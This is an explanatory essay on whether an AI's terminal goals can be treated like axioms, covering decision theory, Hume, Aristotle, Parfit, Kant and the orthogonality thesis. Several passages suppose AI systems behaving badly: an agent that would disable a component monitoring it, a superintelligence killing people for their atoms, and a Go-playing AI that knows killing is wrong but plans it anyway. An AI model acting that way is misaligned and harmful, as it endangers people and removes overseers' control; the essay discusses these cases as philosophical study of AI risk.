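# Can an AI's terminal goals be treated as unexplained axioms, and does instrumental logic follow from them?

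## What are terminal goals, instrumental goals and axioms?

A terminal goal is something that an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, explains the difference with an example. Somebody wants chocolate, and the supermarket a mile down the road has some. To drive there she has to open her car door and get in, and she needs her keys to open the door, so she puts them in her pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket.

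The drive now has no point, and neither does getting into the car or carrying the keys. She takes the keys out of her pocket and orders a chocolate pizza. Every step of the old plan lost its value at once, although the car and the keys hadn't changed, while her wish for chocolate stayed the same and led to a new plan. People adjust their plans like this all the time without effort, but Yudkowsky complains that they become confused when they talk about goals in the abstract. Such talk is common in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers often suppose that a future AI has some terminal goal and then try to work out what the AI would do.

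### Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means

Chocolate is the terminal goal only because the story stops there. If the shopper wants chocolate purely for the pleasure of eating it, that pleasure is her terminal goal and the chocolate is one more means. *Terminal Value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference work for AI researchers, describes a student who studies only to qualify for a job. The student wants good grades in order to get the job, but most people want a job for some further reason, such as the pay. People therefore sometimes call a goal "terminal" when they mean only that some other goal serves it. Writers on advanced AI usually reserve the word for a system's top-level goals, which excludes both its subgoals and whatever its makers wanted when they built it. If a company builds a chess program to make money, making money is the company's goal, not the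 program's.

Chess also shows that a calculation can stop at a goal that isn't terminal. A simple program may look three turns ahead, count the pieces and choose the move that leaves it with the most valuable ones. Its calculation ends at the piece count, but the pieces matter only as a means to winning, and a designer who found a better guide to winning would drop the count. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that all human values might be like this, with "terminal" marking only where a person gives up calculating. Another replied that the word describes what an agent prefers, however far ahead it looks.

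A goal can be both terminal and instrumental. In Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon names knowledge, sight and health as goods that people desire both in themselves and for their results. He distinguishes them from physical training and money-making, which nobody would choose except for their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who desires his child's welfare for the child's sake, but also because he would sleep badly if the child were doing poorly. He would still want the child to do well even if his sleep didn't depend on it. People usually call a goal instrumental only if it would no longer be desired once it stopped being useful, as with the car keys.

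Writers use several terms for roughly the same idea as a terminal goal. Philosophers often write "intrinsic desire" or "ultimate end", Yudkowsky writes "terminal value", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "final goal" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

### A decision system in four parts

English does little to keep the two kinds of goal apart. A man whose sister has pneumonia can say that he wants to save her life and that he wants to give her penicillin, and the verb is the same in both sentences. Yudkowsky therefore sets the language aside and describes an idealised decision system with four parts:

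- The outcomes are the possible results. Here the sister lives or the sister dies.
- The actions are the things the agent can do. Here he gives the penicillin or withholds it.
- The utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The sister living gets 1 and the sister dying gets 0.
- The conditional probabilities state how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, given each action. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and a 0.1 chance of dying. Without it the chances are 0.3 and 0.7.

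From these the system works out the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* an outcome, P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and Σ is an instruction to add up the results over all the outcomes. For the penicillin:

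EU(give) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(withhold) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The system then picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the man gives his sister the penicillin.

The sum contains no term for how much he likes penicillin. The 0.9 is a result, and it changes when his beliefs change. Suppose he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, and for simplicity the two sets of probabilities are swapped. Giving the drug now scores 0.3 and withholding it scores 0.9, so he withholds it out of the same wish to save her. If he instead has his original beliefs but a reversed utility function, in which his sister dying gets 1 and his sister living gets 0, giving the drug scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7. This man also withholds the penicillin, but he does so to murder her. The two men behave identically and differ only in the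 beliefs and utilities that go into the calculation.

The utility function is the part of the system that holds the terminal goal. Someone or something has to supply the 1 and the 0 before the calculation can begin, because the formula doesn't produce them. Decision theorists can also infer numbers of this kind from a large enough set of an agent's preferences between pairs of options. In any single choice the system takes the probabilities as given too, but evidence from a doctor or a clinical trial can correct a wrong probability about penicillin, while no observation shows that the sister's life should have scored 0.4.

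Yudkowsky distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions, though both are numbers. He uses the distinction against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish, so that a mother who helps her son really does it for the happiness of believing that he is well. If that were so, she would not step in front of a truck to push him out of its path, since she would end up dead and not happy. A defender of the claim may answer that she must have valued that choice more than the alternatives. But this only means that the action had the highest expected utility for her, which is true of everything the idealised agent does, selfish or not. It leaves open which outcomes have utility for her, and her son's being alive can be one of them. A terminal goal can therefore concern the world outside the agent rather than the agent's own states of mind.

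A goal is terminal if an agent values it for its own sake, even if other goals matter more to the agent. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would then, in great misery, withhold the penicillin. If a terminal goal had to be something an agent wants whatever else follows, his choice would imply that he had never valued her life for its own sake, which seems plainly false. The four-part system avoids this problem because it assigns utilities to complete outcomes, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own utility. Say that his utility function adds 1 if his sister lives and 1,000 if the Earth survives. Saving her at the expense of the Earth scores 1, and losing her while the Earth survives scores 1,000. Both goals are terminal, but he cares far more about the Earth.

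Instrumental goals do not appear in any of the four parts, which link actions directly to outcomes. They return when the agent has to plan, because it cannot consider every possible sequence of actions and needs shortcuts. If getting into the car reliably leads to the shop, the planner can treat getting into the car as a goal and work out separately how to do it. This shortcut works only while getting into the car still helps the planner reach the shop. Tearing off the door with a steam shovel would achieve the subgoal, but might leave the planner unable to drive there. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the general point that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

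An agent built to spread its genes as widely as possible would eat without a separate terminal goal of eating, as long as it understood that starving would prevent it from having descendants. Drivers likewise open car doors to get in, without any love of opening car doors. Yudkowsky mentions people who miss this and think that such an agent would starve unless its designer also gave it the goal of eating.

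### Axioms, and why people compare goals to them

An axiom is an assumption that a system uses to derive other things but does not itself derive. The best-known example is the parallel postulate in Euclid's geometry. In its modern form it states that, given a straight line and a point not on it, exactly one straight line through the point never meets the first line. Together with Euclid's other axioms, it proves that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. The postulate itself cannot be proved from the other axioms, although mathematicians looked for a proof for some two thousand years. In the nineteenth century they discovered that replacing it with an axiom that allows many parallels through the same point gives a geometry as free of contradiction as Euclid's, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

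Goals resemble axioms in that a chain of reasons for wanting things can end at something wanted for no further reason. A shopper wants her keys to get into the car, the car to reach the shop, and the shop to get chocolate, which she just likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a similar chain about what is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, perhaps that is good because it pleases them, and their being pleased may just be good. This chain concerns what is worth wanting, while the shopper's concerns what she happens to want. That difference matters a good deal, but both chains end at something that supports the earlier steps and has no further support itself. The same is true of the 1 and the 0 in the penicillin case. The expected utilities follow from them roughly as the angle sum follows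 from the postulate, and the calculation works just as well with other numbers, though it may then lead to a different action.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Adirian proposed calling terminal values moral axioms. Another reader objected that ethics is not much like mathematical logic and that the word is likely to mislead, since no real person's ethics comes from a manageable list of clearly stated axioms. This is a good objection when applied to people. The Alignment Forum entry also leaves open whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and describes any they do have as often inconsistent and changeable. The comparison with axioms fits Yudkowsky's four-part system almost exactly, because he designed it with a separate place for the utility function. How well it fits an actual AI depends on how the AI works inside, and according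 to the Alignment Forum entry, the concept of terminal values is of no use for some AIs.

The comparison between terminal goals and axioms has limits even for the idealised system. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so two contradictory axioms ruin the whole system. An agent can still function well with two conflicting terminal goals, such as the brother's concern for his sister and for the Earth, because its utility function weighs one against the other. An axiom can also be explained without being proved. Euclid's system contains no proof of the parallel postulate, but a historian can explain why Euclid adopted it. Similarly, a goal may have no justification, meaning an account of why it is worth having, and still have an explanation, meaning an account of what caused the agent to have it. "She just likes it" may be the shopper's final reason, but a biologist could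 still explain why people like sugar.

### The question, and three ways to read it

Comparing an AI's terminal goals to axioms raises two questions. The first is whether someone reasoning about the AI can assume such a goal as a starting point, without explaining or justifying it. The second is whether the AI's instrumental goals and actions follow from that goal as theorems follow from axioms. People who disagree about either question often interpret it differently, because claims about goals and what follows from them can be about what an agent could want, what it would do, or what it has reason to do.

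One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom thinks such an AI is possible and could be highly intelligent. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

Even if we accept this, we still have to predict what the agent would do. It might count the beach once and stop, keep recounting in case it had made a mistake, or build machines to help. Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on such predictions. For example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs with very different terminal goals would adopt some of the same dangerous means.

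Whether the agent has any reason to count sand is a question in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies what counts in favour of doing one thing rather than another. A philosopher may hold that counting sand is worthless, that wanting to do it gives nobody a reason to do it, and that an agent which spends its existence on it is deeply irrational. The agent would go on counting even if all of this were true. Bostrom therefore separates intelligence from rationality in this sense. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and he warns that a system could fail a philosopher's tests of rationality and still be very powerful.

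## Can a terminal goal stand without a justification?

Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and there may be no reason why it wants this. People also run out of reasons for their goals after a few steps. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume questions an imaginary man who exercises to keep his health. The man wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might instead say that he wants health so he can work, and that he works for money because it buys him pleasure. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

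### Where the questions can lead

If each answer is followed by another "why?", the man's answers can end with something he wants for itself, return to an earlier answer, or go on for ever. Hume rules out the endless series and concludes that "something must be desirable on its own account". Aristotle made much the same argument in *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. He wrote that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

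Neither philosopher spells out what would be wrong with a circle, but a little arithmetic shows it. Suppose a man works to earn money, earns money to buy food, and eats so that he can work, and cares about each of these only as a means to the next. Work is then worth exactly what the money is worth to him, money what the food is worth, and food what the work is worth. If every step is certain to succeed, any number will do. All three could have a utility of 0, or 5, or a million, and nothing in the circle settles which. If each step succeeds only nine times in ten, each thing is worth 0.9 times the next, and going once round the circle gives

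U(work) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × U(work) = 0.729 × U(work)

Only 0 satisfies this, so the man values none of it. An endless chain with the same odds is little better, because either everything in it is worth 0 or each thing must be worth more than the one before it, without limit.

When people say they work to eat and eat to work, they are usually complaining. Goals can support each other in happier ways. A couple may like cooking because it brings their friends round, and like having friends round because it gives them a reason to cook. But presumably they also enjoy each for its own sake, and this enjoyment gives the circle its value.

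An agent whose instrumental goals are worth anything to it therefore has at least one terminal goal, and it may have several. Critics have accused Aristotle of wrongly inferring that all chains of reasons end in the same place from the claim that each chain ends somewhere. A few pages later, though, he allows that there may be more than one end, and he argues separately that happiness is the most final of them. He observes that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for themselves and partly for the sake of happiness, but that nobody chooses happiness for the sake of honour.

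### Ends and the hypotheses of mathematics

Aristotle also came close to calling ends axioms. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," he writes in Book III. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. The doctor assumes the end and works backwards, asking what would produce health, what would produce that, and so on until he reaches something he can do now. He then carries out the steps in reverse order, starting with the last one he found. Aristotle compares this to how a geometer analyzes a construction, by supposing the figure is already drawn and asking what he would have had to draw first. A person deliberating gives up if the search leads to something impossible, such as needing money he can't get.

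Doctors do sometimes deliberate about whether to heal, for example when a dying patient is in great pain. But then the doctor holds another end fixed, perhaps the patient's comfort, and considers further treatment as one way to achieve it. Aristotle's claim is plausible if it is about a single deliberation, in which some end has to stay fixed while the doctor compares the means. It doesn't follow that the doctor can't question that end at another time.

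The comparison with axioms comes in Book VII, where Aristotle writes that in action the end is the first principle, "as the hypotheses are in mathematics". Here a hypothesis is something a mathematician assumes at the start, not a guess to be tested. Argument doesn't teach people the first principles in either field, since every argument has to start from them. Aristotle uses the comparison to explain why a self-indulgent man is harder to reform than a weak-willed one. The weak-willed man chases bodily pleasures against his own judgement, so his friends can appeal to that judgement. They can't do this with the self-indulgent man, because he is convinced that he ought to chase those pleasures.

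For Aristotle, an end can be mistaken even if it isn't derived from anything else. He thinks that virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, gives a person "right opinion about the first principle", which means that the self-indulgent man is wrong about it. Hume agrees that argument can't supply our ultimate ends, but his account doesn't allow for a right opinion about them.

### What "unexplained" can mean

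A person who calls a goal unexplained might mean that it has no justification, that nothing caused it, or that nobody can criticise it. Hume's man can't justify hating pain, and the shopper can't justify liking chocolate, but both attitudes have causes. Hume traces our tastes to the "internal frame and constitution of animals", which he attributes to God. A biologist would point to evolution, since animals that didn't mind injury would tend to leave fewer descendants.

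Aristotle argues that how an end appears to someone depends on his character, which his own repeated actions helped to form, so he is partly responsible for what he now wants. Aristotle compares him to a man who can't call back a stone he has thrown but could have chosen not to throw it. An AI's goals would likewise come from how people built and trained it, even if nobody intended them.

A goal without a justification can still be criticized, although Hume's most famous remark on the subject can suggest otherwise. The remark comes from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses it at length. Hume writes that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. By "reason" he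 means the discovery of truth and falsehood. A preference can be contrary to reason in this sense only if it rests on a false belief, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there, or if it leads him to choose means that won't work. Even then, Hume adds, only the belief is strictly unreasonable. Where there is no such mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the preference, so on this view preferring to save the world is no more reasonable than preferring to save the finger.

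Yet Hume condemned people freely. He points out that the emperor Nero knew all the relevant facts when he killed his mother, Agrippina, and says we detest Nero because he had hardened himself against feelings that we have. Someone who accepts Hume's view can therefore sincerely call the sand-counting AI's goal wasteful or monstrous, but she can't expect to prove it to the AI from premises the AI already accepts.

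An agent can also criticise one of its goals in light of its others. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of a desire for leisure that would get in the way of professional success, which the person cares about more. This kind of criticism requires at least two goals. An AI that wanted only to count sand could criticise its plans as poor ways of counting, but it would have no other goal to weigh the counting against.

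### How far the comparison with axioms goes

Conclusions can follow from a bad goal, just as they can from a false axiom. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if its premises are also true. The theorems of a geometry in which a line has many parallels through a single point follow validly from its axioms, even if physical space doesn't satisfy those axioms. Similarly, in Kant's example, a doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill his victim may reason equally well about doses, and someone can check the poisoner's reasoning without approving of his goal.

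It is less clear what it would mean for a goal to be sound. Hume thought that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false. Wallace and Kiesewetter illustrate the difference with a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. When she notices that she hasn't been yet, she goes shopping rather than giving up the intention as mistaken. If she had believed that she had already been, she would have to give up the belief.

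If Hume is right, no goal can be true in the way that an axiom can. Aristotle could answer that a goal can be good or bad, which is close enough to being true or false. The comparison between goals and axioms also works better for mathematicians who regard axioms as stipulations that are neither true nor false and need only be consistent.

The claim that an agent *has* a certain goal can be true or false, whatever we think of the goal. An argument about what an AI will do might use the premise that its terminal goal is to count sand, and evidence about the AI could show that this premise is wrong. The word "axiom" makes this easy to miss because it suggests a starting point that nobody needs to test.

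Contradictory axioms ruin a logical system, while an agent can still function with conflicting goals. Suppose a system contains both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". From the first we can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", since "A or B" is true if A is. The second rules out rain, so the moon must be made of cheese. We could prove any other statement in the same way, whereas a person who wants both leisure and professional success doesn't end up wanting everything.

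A closer parallel to inconsistent axioms is a circle of preferences. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number for tea would have to be greater than itself. Decision theorists exclude such circles by requiring preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. But a person with circular preferences can still choose between any two of the drinks, and has difficulty only when offered all three.

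Goals also differ from axioms in that a new goal can rule out an action the old goals supported, whereas a new axiom never removes a theorem, since the old proof still works. The brother in Yudkowsky's example would give the penicillin for his sister's sake alone, but not once the Earth's survival was also at stake. Predicting what an AI would do from one of its goals and leaving the others for later is therefore risky, because it assumes that none of the others matters enough to change the result.

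### Do reasons come from desires?

None of this settles whether the sand-counting AI has any reason to count sand. According to a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons for action all come from what it ultimately desires, whereas on a value-based theory it has reason to pursue an end only if the end is worth pursuing, whatever it desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. He ought to press it according to a desire-based theory, but presumably not according to a value-based one, even though pressing it would fit perfectly with everything else he wants and believes.

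Hume probably didn't hold the desire-based theory, though philosophers often call it "Humean". A desire-based theorist would criticise a man who chose his own ruin against his strongest desires, whereas Hume writes that even this choice is not contrary to reason. Many of his readers have concluded that he thought no action could be unreasonable.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for tying reasons to desires in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). Wallace and Kiesewetter trace the argument to the idea that thinking about what to do can lead people to do it. If people have a reason to act, they must be able to become motivated to act by thinking the matter through, and Williams held that this thinking has to begin from something they already care about. He called everything a person cares about that person's "subjective motivational set", which includes loyalties and long-term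 projects as well as cravings. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If careful thought starting from what he cares about could never lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist.

People can still be wrong about their reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. On the version of the theory that bases reasons on the actual facts, she has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even if she thinks she does.

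Ordinary cases also favour the desire-based theory. If one person loves dancing and another detests it, the first has a reason to go to the dance that the second lacks, and the difference in their desires seems to explain why. The theory also appeals to philosophers who doubt that values exist apart from people and what they want.

Its critics answer each of these points. Thomas Scanlon, a defender of value-based reasons, doubts that the desire to dance explains the reason. The explanation may instead be that one of the two people would enjoy the evening and the other wouldn't. Williams's opponents agree that a reason must be capable of moving someone who thinks about it properly, but deny that the thinking has to start from an existing desire. They point out that evidence can convince people of things they had no prior wish to believe, and ask why a reason for action should be different.

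Another objection, from Jean Hampton, is that the rule "take the means to your ends" is itself a norm that is supposed to bind people whether or not they care about it. Philosophers who reject value-based reasons because they think the world contains no objective norms would have to reject this rule too. The objection is effective against anyone who holds the desire-based theory for that reason, but much less so against Williams, whose argument was about motivation.

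The value-based theory is most persuasive when a desire has no apparent point. Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), imagined a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, but not to hear music or news, or even to avoid silence. Quinn thought this urge gave the man no reason to turn on a radio, and it is hard to disagree. If there is nothing to be said for turning on the radio, the fact that he must turn the knob to do it seems to count for nothing. If it did count, people could create reasons by adopting pointless ends, which philosophers call "bootstrapping". A desire-based theorist can reply that nobody could produce reasons this way, because people adopt plans at will but not intrinsic desires. This is a fair answer to the worry about bootstrapping but not to the radio case, because the man never chose his urge, and the sand-counting AI looks a good deal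 like him.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit devised a more elaborate case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains just as most people do, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

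The man has made no factual mistake that a desire-based theorist could correct, and he isn't confused about the means. If his present desires determine his reasons, he has good reason to choose the agony. Parfit thought this was plainly wrong, because the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is no reason to prefer the greater pain. On his view, the preference is irrational in itself.

The desire-based theorist could count a person's future desires as well as his present ones. On Tuesday the man will badly want the pain to stop, and this would give him a reason on Monday to choose the other operation. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe an objection to this move that Parfit himself had pressed. If a desire I don't have now can give me a reason because I will have it next week, it is hard to see why a desire that somebody else has now should not. A theory based on the agent's own desires would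 then move toward requiring concern for everyone.

Sharon Street defended the man more directly in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks the case seems so clear because readers don't imagine it thoroughly. A real person who claimed not to care about Tuesdays would almost certainly have other attitudes that conflicted with this one, and we would be right to suspect that he was confused. Street asks us to imagine instead someone whose indifference fits with his other values, both when he makes plans and when he looks back on his choices. Such a person would be very strange, but Street argues that he would not be making a mistake about his reasons. She takes the same view of other "ideally coherent eccentrics", including a perfectly consistent version of the cruel emperor Caligula.

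Street is right that much of the man's apparent irrationality may come from inconsistencies that readers supply. Parfit's own version is open to this suspicion, because his man minds the pain on Tuesday after dismissing it on Monday. But Parfit's objection was that the preference is arbitrary, and an arbitrary preference can be consistent. The dispute is therefore about whether arbitrariness is a fault in any agent's goals, or only in the goals of agents who already care about treating similar days alike. Imagining the man in more detail doesn't seem able to settle this. Settling it also wouldn't help anyone predict what he will do, since Parfit and Street agree that he will choose the Tuesday operation.

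### Requirements that bind whatever the goal

Immanuel Kant held that some of what we ought to do depends on our ends, but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" as an example of a hypothetical imperative. The LSAT is the entrance test for American law schools, and the imperative does not apply to anyone who has no end that the test would serve. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is a categorical imperative. It applies to a passer-by even if saving people serves none of her ends, and Kant held that it also gives her a reason to help.

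Kant believed that a single principle lay behind all such commands. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he stated it as the requirement to act only on a policy that one could will as a law for everyone. In one of his examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. His policy works only because people generally believe such promises, and nobody would believe them if everyone made them falsely. The man therefore can't will his policy as a universal law, and he must not follow it, however much he wants the money. If Kant is right, every rational agent is subject to this requirement, whatever its terminal goals are.

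Philippa Foot objected that a rule can apply to people who don't care about it without giving them any reason to obey. The rules of a club apply to a visitor who thinks them silly, but he may have no reason to follow them. Christine Korsgaard, a present-day follower of Kant, answers that a visitor can escape a club's rules by leaving, but no one can escape the principles of practical reason while still acting, because we commit ourselves to them by willing anything at all.

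David Enoch has questioned why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature that does everything an agent does except commit itself to Korsgaard's principles. Korsgaard could reply that it isn't an agent, but the shmagent might not care. This is a serious problem if Korsgaard wants to show that the sand-counting AI has reasons it cannot escape, because the AI could design machines and count its beach whether or not this qualified as willing. Even an AI that was subject to Kant's moral law could break it. Kant knew that people often do, which is why he thought they needed imperatives.

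## Can intelligence or reflection overturn a terminal goal?

People often lose interest in goals as they learn more. A boy who wants above all to complete his collection of football cards may not care about it at twenty, and he will probably say that he grew up. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't rely on the AI that counts sand to change in the same way. On this view, it could be clever enough to design its own counting machines and still not decide that the number of grains on a beach hardly matters.

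### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which more or less every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. If an agent's final goal is to count sand, more intelligence just makes it better at getting sand counted.

He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A system also doesn't really have a goal unless that goal connects with the parts that make its decisions, and making the connection may take some intelligence. An intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and knew how to change itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

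Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. One counterexample uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. An AI might want to prove such a statement for the more intelligent being it could become. Making itself more intelligent wouldn't help, because the statement it had to prove would change too. Armstrong also sets aside goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

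Showing that an agent could exist doesn't tell us whether people are likely to build it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that giving a superintelligent AI a chosen goal might be hard even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers replace the claim that such agents are possible with a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the arguments show. The criticism is fair where writers do this. To conclude that we will probably build something like a sand-counting superintelligence, we would need to know how developers train their systems and how often the training goes wrong.

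The thesis can still support a weaker claim without that evidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it as the premise that making a system very capable "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The thesis doesn't imply that counting sand is as good a goal as any other, just as saying that clever people can be cruel doesn't defend cruelty. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the thesis allows for a highly intelligent AI with kind goals as much as for one with bizarre goals.

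### Arguments that such agents can exist

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No agent does better at this than AIXI by more than a fixed margin, and this holds for any goal that a reward signal can measure. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Armstrong therefore imagines a similar being that wants sand counted and has to design an AI that could do the job in our universe. Unless every possible design is a poor one, the AI it chose would be an intelligent sand-counter. It doesn't matter that the designer couldn't exist, since the question is only whether a good design exists.

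Someone who denies the thesis has to hold that, for some goal, even this designer must fail. Armstrong argues that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would then also fail to build such an AI, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself would be unable to, since he counts a society that pursues a goal effectively as an intelligent agent with that goal. He finds this last consequence especially hard to believe, because if aliens threatened to destroy the Earth unless we counted the sand on Boracay, we would organise the count and probably do it well.

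But the threat gives people a reason to count, so counting is only an instrumental goal for them. Armstrong tries to solve this problem by building the threat into the AI. One simple part would measure progress on the counting and punish or erase the rest of the AI if it fell short. The rest would be intelligent, want to survive, and do the work. This design looks fragile because the intelligent part would have a strong reason to disable the simple one.

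His oracle argument is better. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects it to a human-level AI whose goal is to get sand counted. The second AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then picks the one that gets the most sand counted. Together they form a superintelligent sand-counter, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think an oracle is impossible. That is hard to accept, because any superintelligent agent already has to predict the results of its own actions. The argument does assume that the weaker AI would think of the right questions.

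An opponent might make the stronger claim that all superintelligent AIs would converge on a few goals. Armstrong replies that most designers would try to prevent this, since an AI that drifted from its designer's goal would be less useful to the designer. He also quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. This comparison proves little, because a superintelligent AI, unlike a chess program, would have extensive information about hungry people. Armstrong admits that he hasn't proved the thesis for AIs that people could actually build. For these he defends the weaker conclusion that high intelligence rules out very few final goals.

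Arbital gives a more direct argument. Suppose aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plans would produce the most. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need to answer the same two factual questions. Wanting the paperclips should therefore add no difficulty beyond that of making them.

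Some goals are hopeless for everyone, whatever their reason for pursuing them. SHA-512 is a procedure that turns any computer file into a random-looking string of 512 ones and zeros. Imagine an agent that wants the SHA-512 code of a complete description of the universe to be all zeros as often as possible. There are 2⁵¹² possible codes, or about 10¹⁵⁴, and nobody knows a better way to get all zeros than trying things at random. An agent that wanted this for its own sake would fail however intelligent it was, but so would people working for the aliens' money, because the difficulty comes from the goal itself.

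In its weak form, the claim is that a paperclip-maximising agent exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that this agent needs no blind spots or complications that a paid paperclip-maker could do without. The strong form could be false. If an AI could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, that failure might damage its thinking elsewhere, and an AI that made paperclips for pay would outdo it. Arbital counts such a defect as evidence against the thesis, so the thesis isn't true merely by definition.

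Wanting paperclips is different from believing that 2 + 2 = 5, though a sceptic may suspect that arguments like these would allow an intelligent mind to do either. A mind that added wrongly would make bad plans whatever it wanted, so we wouldn't expect it to be very intelligent. According to Arbital, a desire for paperclips doesn't impair planning in this way, because an AI with that desire can see as well as anyone why scientific research would be useful.

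Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high if it covers the most efficient agents possible. He thought there was a significant chance that only some goals would stay stable in powerful AI systems. These might be goals about a system's own sensory data, which are easier to supervise when the system retrains itself. Human values seemed to him less likely to stay stable than a goal of making paperclips, so this instability would make it harder to build a kind AI.

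### Would it discover that its goal is wrong?

Many people first object to the thesis on moral grounds. They expect a superintelligent AI to work out right and wrong as it works out physics, and to stop killing people for their atoms once it finds that this is wrong. Bostrom warns against assuming that an AI would share our reactions, and borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed monstrous aliens carrying off women. The artists found the women attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant insect would. A believer in objective morality can answer that wrongness, unlike sex appeal, doesn't depend on anybody's tastes.

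Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows that this answer requires three claims: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that has learned them will act on them. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and all three claims are controversial. Someone who gave the first claim a probability of 0.6, and each of the others 0.6 given the ones before it, would give the combination a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

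The step from knowing what is right to acting on it is the hardest to establish. Suppose an AI only wants to win at the game Go, and the true morality is the Ten Commandments. The AI could easily work out that killing everyone would break the commandments, and could even agree that this made the killing wrong. But unless that knowledge also motivated it, the AI would treat it as one more fact about the world and go on planning to win at Go.

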